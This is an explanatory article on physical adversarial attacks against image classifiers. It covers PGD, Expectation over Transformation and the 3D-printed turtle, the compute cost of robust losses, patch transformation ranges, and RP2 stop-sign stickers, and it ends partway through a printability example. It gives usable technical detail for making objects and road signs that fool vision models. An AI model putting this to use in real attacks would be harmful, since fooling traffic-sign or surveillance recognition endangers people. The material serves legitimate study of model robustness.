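# Robust loss functions in adversarial example generation: what they cost and what they gain in physical attacks

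## Standard losses, robust losses and how their cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The alteration is called the perturbation. It can be a faint change to every pixel of an image file, or something physical, such as a sticker, a printed patch or the painted surface of a toy.

A physical attack involves more steps than an attack on an image file, which goes straight to the model. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four stages: the attacker computes the perturbation, the attacker manufactures it, a camera or other sensor captures it, and the model processes the result. Colour shifts in printing, awkward camera angles and changes in lighting can each weaken the perturbation or wipe it out.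 Attackers respond by computing the perturbation against many simulated versions of the printing, viewing and lighting. This takes more computation, often tens of times more, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more often the finished object works.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model, including its parameters. Such an attacker can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and must query the model once for each. The arithmetic below assumes white-box access.

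### The attack loss and projected gradient descent

An attacker needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wrong answer they want. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers also minimise in training. For an image x and a class y, it is J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that class. J is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

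In training, the developer changes the model's weights to make J small for the correct class. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to make the attack loss, A, small. In a targeted attack, A is J for the target class, so a low value means that the model's output is close to that class. In an untargeted attack, A is minus J for the true class, so a low value means that the output is far from the true class.

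The attacker also accepts some limit on the perturbation, which would otherwise be free to replace the image altogether. A common limit, ε, caps the change to any one pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then works as follows, with δ for the perturbation:

1. Start with δ = 0, or with small random values.
2. Run x + δ forward through the model and compute A.
3. Work backward through the model to get g, the gradient of A with respect to δ.
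4. Replace δ with δ − α·sign(g). This moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that should lower A.
5. Clip δ so that no pixel has changed by more than ε and all pixels stay in the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the number of updates reaches N.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one pass, which is one forward and one backward computation through the model for one input. If the attacker takes a single step of size ε from the original image, the procedure reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, which has been the standard benchmark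 since.

### What a photograph does to a perturbation

All of this treats the image as a fixed file. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested what happens when the image is printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet image classifier, using standard losses that made no allowance for the camera. They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer and photographed the sheets in normal indoor light with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out each picture. They then ran the classifier on the crops.

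They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of perturbed images that the model classifies correctly once they are photographed. It counts only images that the model got right when clean and wrong when perturbed, so a high rate is bad for the attacker.

They compared three attacks. The "fast" attack takes one step. The "basic iterative" attack takes many small steps away from the true class. The "least-likely class" attack takes many small steps towards whichever class the model considered least plausible, which makes it a targeted attack. These are the results on randomly chosen images, with ε = 16 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale:

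| Attack | Steps N | Accuracy on perturbed files | Accuracy on photos of perturbed images | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 20 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The order reversed in print, where the least-likely-class attack, nearly perfect on the digital files, was the weakest of the three. Photographing an image causes some errors by itself, so the fairer comparison is with photos of clean images. Against those, the fast attack lowered the model's accuracy by 43 points, the basic iterative attack by 24 and the least-likely-class attack by 11. Each row is based on only 102 images, fewer after exclusions, so small gaps mean little, but a jump from 12.5% to 72.2% is too large to attribute to chance. The scoring was also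 lenient toward the least-likely-class attack because it counted the attack as surviving whenever the model's answer was still wrong, even if that answer was no longer the target.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of perturbation each attack finds. Many small steps let the optimiser exploit fine patterns in exact pixel values, which they call "subtle co-adaptations", and printing and photography blur these patterns away. A second experiment, limited to images where the attack had already worked on the file and the model was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer, fits this account. Destruction fell to 5.1% for the fast attack but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the iterative attacks, although such confident attacks might be expected to survive best. When they altered the images in software, changes to brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while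 blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80–90% of the iterative examples.

Part of the gap may arise because the fast attack's perturbation is bigger. It moves practically every pixel by the full ε, whereas the iterative attacks often stop short of that limit. The experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of fineness. Either way, twenty times the computation on a standard loss produced a worse physical attack, which suggests that an attacker with computation to spare should change what the loss measures before adding steps.

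### Three forms of loss

The obvious change is to make the loss account for the effects of printing and photographing the perturbation. Let t be a transformation, meaning any change between the perturbation as designed and the input that the model receives, such as a rotation, a shadow or a printing error. Let T be the probability distribution over the transformations that the attacker wants the perturbation to survive.

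| Loss | What the attacker minimises |
|---|---|
| Standard | A(x + δ) |
| Mean over transformations | 𝔼ₜ[A(t(x + δ))] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ A(tₖ(x + δ)) |
| Worst case over transformations | maxₜ A(t(x + δ)) |

The standard loss is computed on one fixed version of the input. The mean loss averages over the transformations T, but the attacker can't evaluate every possible angle and shadow, so they draw K transformations at random and average the loss over those. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this approach Expectation over Transformation (EOT) and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle. The worst-case loss uses only the transformation under which the perturbation performs worst.

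The two robust losses, mean and worst-case, can rank perturbations differently. Suppose an attacker wants a targeted error from ten viewing angles. A "sharp" sticker gives the target class a probability of 0.9 at nine angles and 0.01 at the tenth, while a "flat" sticker gives it 0.55 at all ten. Minimising the mean loss favours the sharp sticker (about 0.56, against 0.60 for the flat one), but minimising the worst-case loss favours the flat one (0.60, against 4.6). Only the flat sticker fools the model from all ten angles, because its target probability of 0.55 leaves at most 0.45 for any other class. A lower mean loss therefore does not guarantee a higher success rate.

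An attacker's robust loss takes the mean or maximum over transformations, and the attacker adjusts the perturbation while the model's weights stay fixed. In statistics, "robust loss" has a meaning unrelated to attacks: a loss that gives outliers less weight, such as the Huber loss. In the literature on defences, the model's developer wants robustness. Mądry and colleagues train a model by adjusting its weights to minimise what they call the "adversarial loss", the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

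Physical attacks often also add penalties to the loss. A printability penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A smoothness penalty, usually total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle more than broad patches of colour. Both take little computation because the attacker computes them from the perturbation's own pixels. For a colour patch of 128 by 128 pixels, total variation takes about 100,000 subtractions, while one pass through a typical image classifier takes billions of operations. The attacker also computes total variation only once per step, however many transformations they sample. Some penalties take more computation. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, hide patches along the edges of traffic signs, and one of their terms compares textures by running the patch through a second neural network.

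Penalties that take little compute do not seem to be a substitute for transformations. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moved a virtual camera around them. Patches optimised without EOT worked almost only from the view they were made for, and strong EOT considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked. Changing the strength of the printability and smoothness penalties hardly affected that range. Most of the gain from EOT came from rotation, scale and perspective, and blur and noise on their own had almost no effect.

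### Counting the passes

In a standard attack each of the N steps takes one pass. If a pass takes c seconds, the whole attack takes

N × c.

With the mean over K sampled transformations, each step needs K passes, one per transformed input. The attacker also has to make each transformed input and carry the gradient back through the transformation. If that takes r seconds, the whole attack takes

N × K × (c + r).

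When r is tiny, as it is for rotating a small image, the robust attack takes K times as much computation as the standard one. When the transformation requires rendering a 3D scene, r can exceed c, and the robust attack takes more than K times as much.

With a worst-case loss, an attacker who tries K transformations and keeps only the most harmful needs K forward passes but only one backward pass. If the two kinds of pass take about the same computation, this is a little over half the work of running both for every transformation. An attacker who instead uses gradients to search for the most harmful transformation has to compute the steps of that search.

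Ji and colleagues average over only four sampled transformations per step. They explain that a larger number would make the patch more robust but "linearly increases computational cost", which is the factor K in the formula. (They call that number N. Other papers use K for the number of steps, so it is worth checking which one a reported figure refers to.)

With N = 100 steps, K = 40 transformations and c = 10 milliseconds, and with r ignored for now, the standard attack makes 100 passes and takes one second. The robust attack makes 4,000 passes, or 40 seconds of work. If each transformation adds 2 milliseconds, the total rises to 48 seconds. If each one requires a 50-millisecond render, the total rises to four minutes, most of it spent rendering.

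Forty seconds of work can finish in less than forty seconds, because the K passes within a step are independent and a graphics processor with room to spare can run them in parallel. The steps themselves have to run in order, since each starts from the perturbation that the last one produced. Running passes in parallel also takes more memory. The backward half of a pass uses the intermediate results of the forward half, so processing forty inputs at once means storing forty sets of results. An attacker who is short of memory can run the inputs one at a time and add up the gradients. This takes longer but produces the same update if the model treats each input separately, as most do at test time.

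| Arrangement | Passes | Elapsed time | Inputs held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, N = 100 | 100 | 1 s | 1 |
| Robust, N = 100, K = 40, one at a time | 4,000 | 40 s | 1 |
| Robust, N = 100, K = 40, in batches of 10 | 4,000 | 4 s at best | 10 |
| Robust, N = 100, K = 40, all at once | 4,000 | 1 s at best | 40 |
| Robust, N = 4,000, K = 1 | 4,000 | 40 s | 1 |

The "at best" figures assume that a batch takes no longer than a single input, which is optimistic for a large model that already keeps the processor busy with one input.

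In measured attacks, computation, running time and memory use do not change in proportion. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026) describes perturbations that stop models from working out where someone took a photograph. Its method does more computation than PGD but finishes sooner, partly because it pursues five intermediate targets in parallel and partly because it reaches its goal early more often. It uses about 6 GB of memory, compared with 4 GB for PGD. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), an attack called NCS took 288 seconds, nearly fourteen times as long as PGD's 21, but used only 1.7 times the memory.

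Memory can also limit what researchers can test. Some defences clean up each input through a long random sampling process before classifying it, and an attack that uses the full gradient has to backpropagate through the whole process. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), earlier attacks on such defences used fewer sampling steps because the whole process did not fit in memory. Surviving a shortened attack like this is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

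### One transformation per step

In the last row of the table, K = 1, so at each step the attacker draws one random transformation, makes one pass and updates the perturbation. This takes about as much compute as a step on a standard loss. The attack is still robust because the attacker draws a different transformation at each step, so over many steps the perturbation is optimized against the whole range of transformations.

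The gradient from one random view is right on average but can be well off on any single step. Averaging K views reduces the error by a factor of roughly the square root of K, so forty samples make it a little over six times smaller. An attacker with K = 1 usually has to take smaller steps, and more of them, so the computation saved by reducing K may be lost to a larger N. Parallel hardware cannot shorten this sequence of steps. In the table, 4,000 single-sample steps take 40 seconds regardless of how many processors are available.

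More samples tend to make an attack stronger when the number of steps stays fixed. *DRIFT* (2025) reports this for attacks with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step on a randomised defence, with partly diminishing returns when the perturbation is small. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) studies attacks that carry over from one model to another and varies the number of transformed views from 10 to 101. Success generally rises with more views, though for some methods it levels off. The paper therefore holds the number of views equal across methods, because a method could otherwise win just by using more of them, and reports time and memory separately. Comparisons between standard and robust attacks need the same caution. If the robust attack gets forty times the passes, the standard attack should also be tested with forty times the passes. Judging by the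 printed photographs of Kurakin and colleagues, the extra passes would probably not help it much, but those results cover only one classifier and at most twenty steps.

### Who pays, and how often

The attacker does all of the N × K computation while making the perturbation. A finished sticker needs no more, however many cameras see it. For an attacker who wants a single working object, the difference between one second and forty hardly matters compared with the time it takes to print and apply the sticker.

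The extra time matters a great deal when many perturbations are needed. At the rates above, generating a separate perturbation for each of 10,000 benchmark images, one at a time, takes under three hours with the standard loss and more than four and a half days with the robust one. Even standard attacks take a lot of compute at that scale. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that the usual 20 to 100 PGD steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as running the model once, counting forward and backward passes separately.

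Adversarial training takes even more computation, because the developer makes fresh perturbations throughout training so that the model learns to resist them. According to Hou and colleagues, the common ten-step version takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 images for 100 rounds, which requires five million perturbations. At ten steps each and 10 milliseconds a pass, they take about six days of serial work with a standard loss, and more than seven months with 40 transformations per step.

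Much research tries to avoid even the computation that standard losses require. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the attack steps with a penalty that takes as much computation as 2.8 of them. On small images of handwritten digits, they match 40-step training, but only against very small perturbations. Saving time can also increase memory use. *SORA* (2026) reports that ATAS, a fast training method, needed too much memory to run on the TinyImageNet dataset with a high-end consumer graphics card.

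### Three places to measure success

The measured benefit of all this computation depends on where the attack is tested. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error, means little without the test conditions.

The easiest test uses the untransformed input, the exact file that the attacker optimised. A standard attack should do very well here, since this is what its loss measures. A robust attack may do slightly worse, because its loss covers many views of the input.

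The next test is a simulation. The tester applies random transformations to the finished perturbation and measures the share of them under which the model still errs. This share is the perturbation's transform-robustness. The transformations should be newly drawn, because a perturbation can overfit to the samples used to optimise it. They usually come from the same family as those in the loss, though, so the test shows whether the optimisation worked but not whether that family resembles real physical conditions.

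Only a physical test can settle whether an attack works on a real object. Somebody has to make the object, photograph it under stated conditions and run the model on the photographs. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene. They also predicted the results in the common way, by warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image. The overall success rates were similar, at 51.7% in simulation and 45.3% in the photographs, but the simulation was far off at some distances and angles. Within one metre and at 45 degrees or more from the original view, the predicted success rate was 59.9% and the real one was 0.19%, because a warped flat picture stays legible at angles where paper on a real surface does not. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, the simulation underestimated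 success, predicting 13.9% when the real rate was 24.7%.

Photographs also have limits as evidence. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use, and that a surveillance system that loses a person in one frame may detect them again in the next.

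## The 3D-printed turtle: averaging the loss over rendered views

In July 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples were no threat to self-driving cars, because a moving car sees every object at many sizes and angles. Standard attacks were fragile to such changes. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 classified as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label.

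In an early version of their EOT paper, Athalye and colleagues tried three ways of perturbing a cat image so that a classifier would label it an oil filter at any zoom level from 1x to 5x. Ordinary PGD produced an image that worked only at 1x. Optimising over five fixed zoom levels produced an image that worked at those five but failed in between. Drawing new random zoom levels at every step produced one that worked across the whole range. The test used only one image and one target, but it helps explain why EOT samples views at random. With a short fixed list of views, the optimiser can find a pattern tuned to exactly those views, and fresh random draws prevent that.

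### The objective

The full EOT problem has a goal and a constraint:

maximise 𝔼ₜ[log P(y | t(x′))]

subject to 𝔼ₜ[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one (x + δ in the earlier notation) and y is the target class. Since log P is minus the targeted attack loss, maximising its mean minimises the mean loss over transformations. EOT caps the average difference d that a viewer would see after the transformation, whereas PGD caps the change to each pixel of a file.

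This matters for a solid object because x is its texture, a flat image wrapped around the shape, and a change to the texture is visible only from some angles. The more of the rendered views a repainted spot fills, the more it adds to the average distance, and a spot that no view shows adds nothing. Athalye and colleagues measure d in LAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

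PGD can enforce its limit by clipping pixels one at a time. No such simple clip exists for an average over thousands of renderings, so the authors use the Lagrangian form of the problem, which turns the constraint into a penalty:

maximise 𝔼ₜ[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

Increasing the weight λ makes the perturbation fainter but the attack weaker. The attacker still clips colours to the valid range. To compute the penalty, they must also apply each transformation to the original texture, but this needs no extra pass through the classifier.

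What makes the problem tractable is that the gradient can move inside the expectation:

∇𝔼ₜ[A(t(x′))] = 𝔼ₜ[∇A(t(x′))]

For a finite list of transformations, the expectation is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the weighted sum of the individual gradients. This extends to continuous ranges of angles and brightness under mild conditions. The probabilities must not depend on the texture, which is true of camera angles. The attacker can therefore draw K transformations and average their gradients to get an estimate that is correct on average. The worst-case loss has no equivalent shortcut, since the worst of K sampled views may be far from the worst of all views. The same identity holds when the defender supplies the randomness, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used it against classifiers that randomly transform their inputs.

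### Rendering as a linear map

Rotation and rescaling of a flat picture are easy to differentiate. To attack a toy turtle, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the turtle's texture, which means differentiating through the transformation that turns the texture into an image of a solid object seen from some angle.

Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the renderer. Once the pose, the lighting and the camera position are fixed, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted mix of a few texture pixels plus a constant. The whole rendering is then

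t(x) = Mx + b,

where M is a large matrix that records which texture pixels appear where, and b holds the background. A standard renderer already works out which point of the texture lands on which point of the screen. The authors modified one so that it returned this information, and they built M from it.

The classifier's backward pass gives a loss gradient for each pixel of the rendered image, and multiplying these gradients by the transpose of the same matrix M gives the gradient for each texture pixel. If an image pixel is 70% texture pixel A and 30% texture pixel B, and its loss gradient is 2, it contributes 1.4 to A's gradient and 0.6 to B's. Texture pixels on the far side of the turtle have no weight in M, so their gradient from this view is zero. This is one reason a single view is not enough to optimize the whole texture.

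M and b are valid for only one pose. Turning the turtle by a few degrees moves every texture pixel on the screen and hides some of them, so the attacker must rerun the renderer for each new pose. For a given pose, the attacker can change the texture repeatedly without rerunning the renderer, because M does not depend on the texture.

This form handles simple lighting and printing errors well because they only scale or shift colours. Shiny surfaces and detailed scenes need the more elaborate renderers that later attacks use. *Tex3D* (2026) still uses EOT, applying it to textures on objects that robots handle so that the models controlling the robots fail at their tasks.

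### Reusing rendered views

For the 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 40 views. New poses took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step and required at least 8 new poses in each batch.

At the maximum rate of reuse, the attacker renders 8 views per step where they would otherwise render 40, a fifth as many. The number of classifier passes does not fall at all. The texture has changed since the last step, so the image from an old pose has changed too, and the classifier has to process it again. In the N × K cost model, the total becomes

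N × (K × c + K_new × r),

with K_new for the number of new poses per step, c for the time of a pass and r for the time of a rendering. (Multiplying the texture by a stored M also takes time, but usually very little.)

The time this saves depends on r. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures of 100 steps, 10 milliseconds per pass and 50 milliseconds per rendering. It leaves out the 32 extra renderings that the first batch needs.

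| Scheme | Renderings | Passes | Time, one task after another | Time, rendering alongside the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new views per step | 4,000 | 4,000 | 240 s | 200 s |
| 40 views per step, 8 of them new | 800 | 4,000 | 80 s | 40 s |
| 8 new views per step, no reuse | 800 | 800 | 48 s | 40 s |

If a rendering took only 2 milliseconds, reuse would cut the first figure from 48 seconds to about 42, which is hardly worth the effort. The last column assumes that one processor renders the next poses while another runs the classifier, which is possible because rendering a pose does not require the current texture.

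Reusing views weakens the sampling argument, though. When all 40 views are new, they are independent of the current texture, so their average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all possible views. The optimiser has already partly fitted the texture to any reused view, so a batch with many of them slightly underestimates the texture's average loss over all possible views.

The errors also persist. If one batch contains too many views from above, an all-new batch will probably correct the imbalance at the next step, whereas a batch with 32 old views carries most of it forward. When the attacker replaces a fifth of the batch at each step, a view stays for five steps on average. If the texture changes little in that time, the sampling error accumulated over many steps works out to about 2.2 times what it would be with all-new batches when the attacker drops the oldest views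 first, and about 3 times when they drop views at random.

By this measure, using 40 views, 8 of them new, does no better in the long run than using 8 new views alone. The reused views make each step steadier, which may allow bigger steps, and they show whether recent changes have spoiled the attack from angles where it used to work. Based on the table, the 32 additional passes take no extra time if rendering runs alongside the classifier and add 32 seconds if it doesn't, so reuse is probably more worthwhile in the first case. Athalye and colleagues do not compare their scheme with either alternative, so how much reuse helped or hurt the turtle is unknown.

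People who train neural networks face a similar choice when reading and preparing the data takes longer than learning from it. In *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019) used each piece of data twice and needed less fresh data in all but one comparison. When the data came over a network, reuse cut one training time by a factor of 3.25. *Stochastic Optimization with Laggard Data Pipelines* (2020) shows in theory that more steps on the same data can speed up the optimisation but cannot remove the error from sampling too little.

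More recent evidence is less encouraging for small batches. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, trained a small language model with four consecutive steps on every batch. With batches of 512, the model reached the same loss as ordinary training with 22% as much fresh data, but with batches of 32 it needed more fresh data than ordinary training. At best, reuse matched ordinary training in steps, time and energy. The turtle attack differs because it replaces at least a fifth of the batch each time and optimizes a texture rather than a language model, but the result is still a reason to test reuse before assuming it has no drawbacks.

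### Results in simulation

All the experiments attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. The flat-image test used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with one value of λ throughout. The transformations were rotation by up to 22.5° in either direction, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, small changes in brightness, random noise and any shift that kept the picture in the frame.

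The 3D test used ten digital models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes for each. The object could turn to any angle against a plain background of any colour from near-black to white. Each of the 200 pairs of object and target was optimised with four values of λ, which took 800 runs and four times the computation. Choosing λ can therefore add as much computation as a fourfold increase in K, although the computation per step does not reflect this.

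Of the examples that still succeeded on more than 90% of 100 new transformations, they report keeping the one with the smallest λ. But in their formula a larger λ gives a fainter perturbation, so one would expect them to keep the one with the largest. They may have defined λ the other way round in their code.

| Test | Examples | Random transformations for each | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, perturbed | Mean transform-robustness |
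|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 3D objects | 200 | 100 | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |

Transform-robustness here counts only views in which the classifier chose the exact target. The 3D results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points compared with 4.4 for the flat images. Most objects did very well and a minority did badly. Since the 3D average is below the 90% threshold, some pairs must have missed it at all four values of λ.

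The classifier mislabeled the perturbed 3D objects in nearly 99% of views, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted any error, though it already got 31% of views wrong with the original textures. In about 15% of views the wrong answer was not the target, so the difference between the two tests comes mostly from the difficulty of getting the classifier to choose one particular class from every angle.

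### The printed turtle and baseball

For the physical test, the authors printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso", using a commercial full-colour 3D printer. They could not sample real photographs during the optimisation, so they widened the simulated distribution to cover the camera, the room and the printer's colour errors. These were the ranges, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1 and distances in the renderer's own units:

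| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sideways and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background colour, each channel | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 |

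The separate shifts of red, green and blue simulate printing errors, which differed from one print to the next. The farthest camera is only 20% farther away than the nearest, so the turtle's reputation for fooling a classifier from every viewpoint is based on free rotation at a nearly constant distance.

In 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and the baseball an espresso 59 times. It labelled unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time.

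The turtle did about as well as the average simulated object, and the baseball did much worse. The 23-point gap is too big to be chance in 100 photographs, but with only two objects it is impossible to tell whether the shape, the target class or the print was responsible. The photographs show that adversarial examples made with EOT can still work after being manufactured and photographed with a real camera. They don't show how much of the 82% a loss that takes less compute would have achieved, because the experiment didn't include a printed turtle optimised for a single view. The evidence on that comes from the zoomed cat, where a standard loss failed as soon as the size changed.

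### How wide the distribution should be

The attacker chooses the distribution T. A wider distribution usually requires a more visible perturbation, because a single set of colours has to produce the target class under every condition in the range. The two simulated tests fit this pattern. The average perturbation per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the 3D objects, which could turn to any angle, than for the flat images, which turned by at most 22.5°. The tests also differed in other ways, so the wider range may not explain the whole difference.

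Some distributions of transformations have no solution. If T included a transformation that replaced every pixel with random noise, no texture could influence the classifier under that transformation. Less extreme distributions can also be too wide to solve within a given limit on the perturbation's visibility.

When the size of the perturbation is fixed, making it work over a wider range of transformations has to lower its success rate. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues measured this in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) using adversarial patches, which are opaque squares that push any picture towards a target class. They optimised patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, over a restricted range of transformations, then tested them over the full range.

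For rotation within the picture, patches optimised over a wide range of angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average. The authors suggest that each region of a narrow-range patch can be tuned to one orientation, whereas averaging over many angles favours patterns that work moderately well at all of them. Size affected success more than rotation did, and success fell sharply once a patch took up less than about 30% of the image's width. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did at large ones.

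They also tested what happens when an attacker prepares for the wrong conditions. They placed patches on the part of the image that most influenced the classifier, on the part that least influenced it, or at random. These are the success rates for the 15 target classes in the middle of the ranking:

| Placement during optimisation | Tested on most influential part | Tested at random | Tested on least influential part |
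|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential part | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least influential part | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches optimised for random positions did well nearly everywhere. They were clearly worse only in the least influential part of the image, where patches optimised for that spot beat them by 12 points. At random positions, those specialised patches scored 19 points lower than the patches optimised for random positions.

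Three members of the same group returned to the question with a simulated 3D camera. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, chose 15 target classes, five easy, five middling and five hard, and averaged each patch's success over the full range of test views:

| Motion | Range during optimisation | Easy targets | Middling targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning away from the camera | none | 34% | 26% | 6% |
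| | ±20° | 43% | 34% | 9% |
| | ±40° | 48% | 45% | 9% |
| | ±60° | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Rotating within the picture | none | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| | ±45° | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| | ±90° | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| | ±180° | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Distance (arbitrary units) | 7 only | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| | 6 to 8 | 53% | 41% | 13% |
| | 5 to 9 | 56% | 52% | 14% |
| | 4 to 10 | 67% | 57% | 20% |

The two papers disagree less about the benefit of wider rotation ranges than Lennon and colleagues suggest. In both, patches had a higher average but a lower peak when the range was wide. An attacker cares about the peak if they know the camera's angle and about the average if they don't.

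Adding some variation always helped, but the later paper's figures do not quite support its conclusion that wider ranges helped in every experiment. The middling targets gained nothing when the range of rotation doubled from ±90° to ±180°, and the figure for the hard targets fell from 4% to 2% when the range doubled from ±45° to ±90°. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little with five classes in each group, but there is no sign that a wider range can make up for a difficult target class.

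Viewing angle also limits flat patches. Success dropped steeply when a patch was turned about 60° from the camera and was close to zero by 70° in almost every case, even for patches optimised for angles up to 60°. At such angles, a flat patch looks very narrow and little of its detail is visible. A patch that worked perfectly up to 65° and never beyond would average only 72% over the test range, so the 52% for easy targets is better than it looks. The turtle avoids this problem because some of its painted surface faces the camera from any side.

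The best range of transformations is therefore the one that will actually occur in the attack. A road sign stays upright, so optimising for upside-down signs sacrifices some success without any benefit. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) limits perspective changes to 35° and lightness changes to 20%, on the grounds that overly complex transformations make it difficult for the optimisation to converge.

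That suggests that covering a wider T well also takes more computation, though widening T adds no passes by itself. Lennon and colleagues optimised every patch on the same 6,400 images, however wide the range. A wide-range patch was therefore optimised on fewer examples of any particular angle, and more steps or a larger K might recover some of its lost peak. They did not test this. Yuan and Zhang's comparison cannot settle it either, because their strong EOT setting both raised the number of views per step from four to eight and widened the rotation range from ±5° to ±20°.

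## Stickers on stop signs: averaging over photographs and synthetic changes

Athalye and colleagues could choose the object they printed, and they photographed it from a nearly constant distance. Someone attacking a stop sign has to alter an existing object, which a passing camera records first from far away and then from close up. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) introduces Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) for this setting and uses it to make black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Like EOT, RP2 averages the attack loss over many views, but many of its views are photographs of a real sign.

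### The objective, term by term

RP2 starts from a standard loss on a single image:

minimise λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here f is the classifier, y* is the target class and J is the attack loss. The first term penalises large perturbations, whereas PGD sets a hard limit on their size. With p = 1 it adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and with p = 2 it takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

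An attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't change the background. RP2 therefore multiplies δ by a mask M, which is one where stickers may go and zero elsewhere. Eykholt and colleagues place the mask by running the optimisation twice, which roughly doubles the computation. In the first run the perturbation may cover the whole sign, and p = 1 concentrates the changes in the few areas where they have the most effect. They then draw a mask over those areas, in a shape that could pass for graffiti, and run the optimisation again with p = 2.

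The next term deals with printing. Sharif and colleagues devised the non-printability score (NPS) in 2016 for patterned eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. The attacker lists the colours P that the printer can reproduce. For each different colour p̂ in the perturbation, they multiply together its distances to all the colours in P, and then they add up the products:

NPS = Σ_p̂ Π_p′∈P |p̂ − p′|

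Suppose the printer can reproduce only black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and distance means ordinary straight-line distance between colours:

| Colour in the perturbation | Distance to black | Distance to white | Distance to red | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.17 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
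| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0 |

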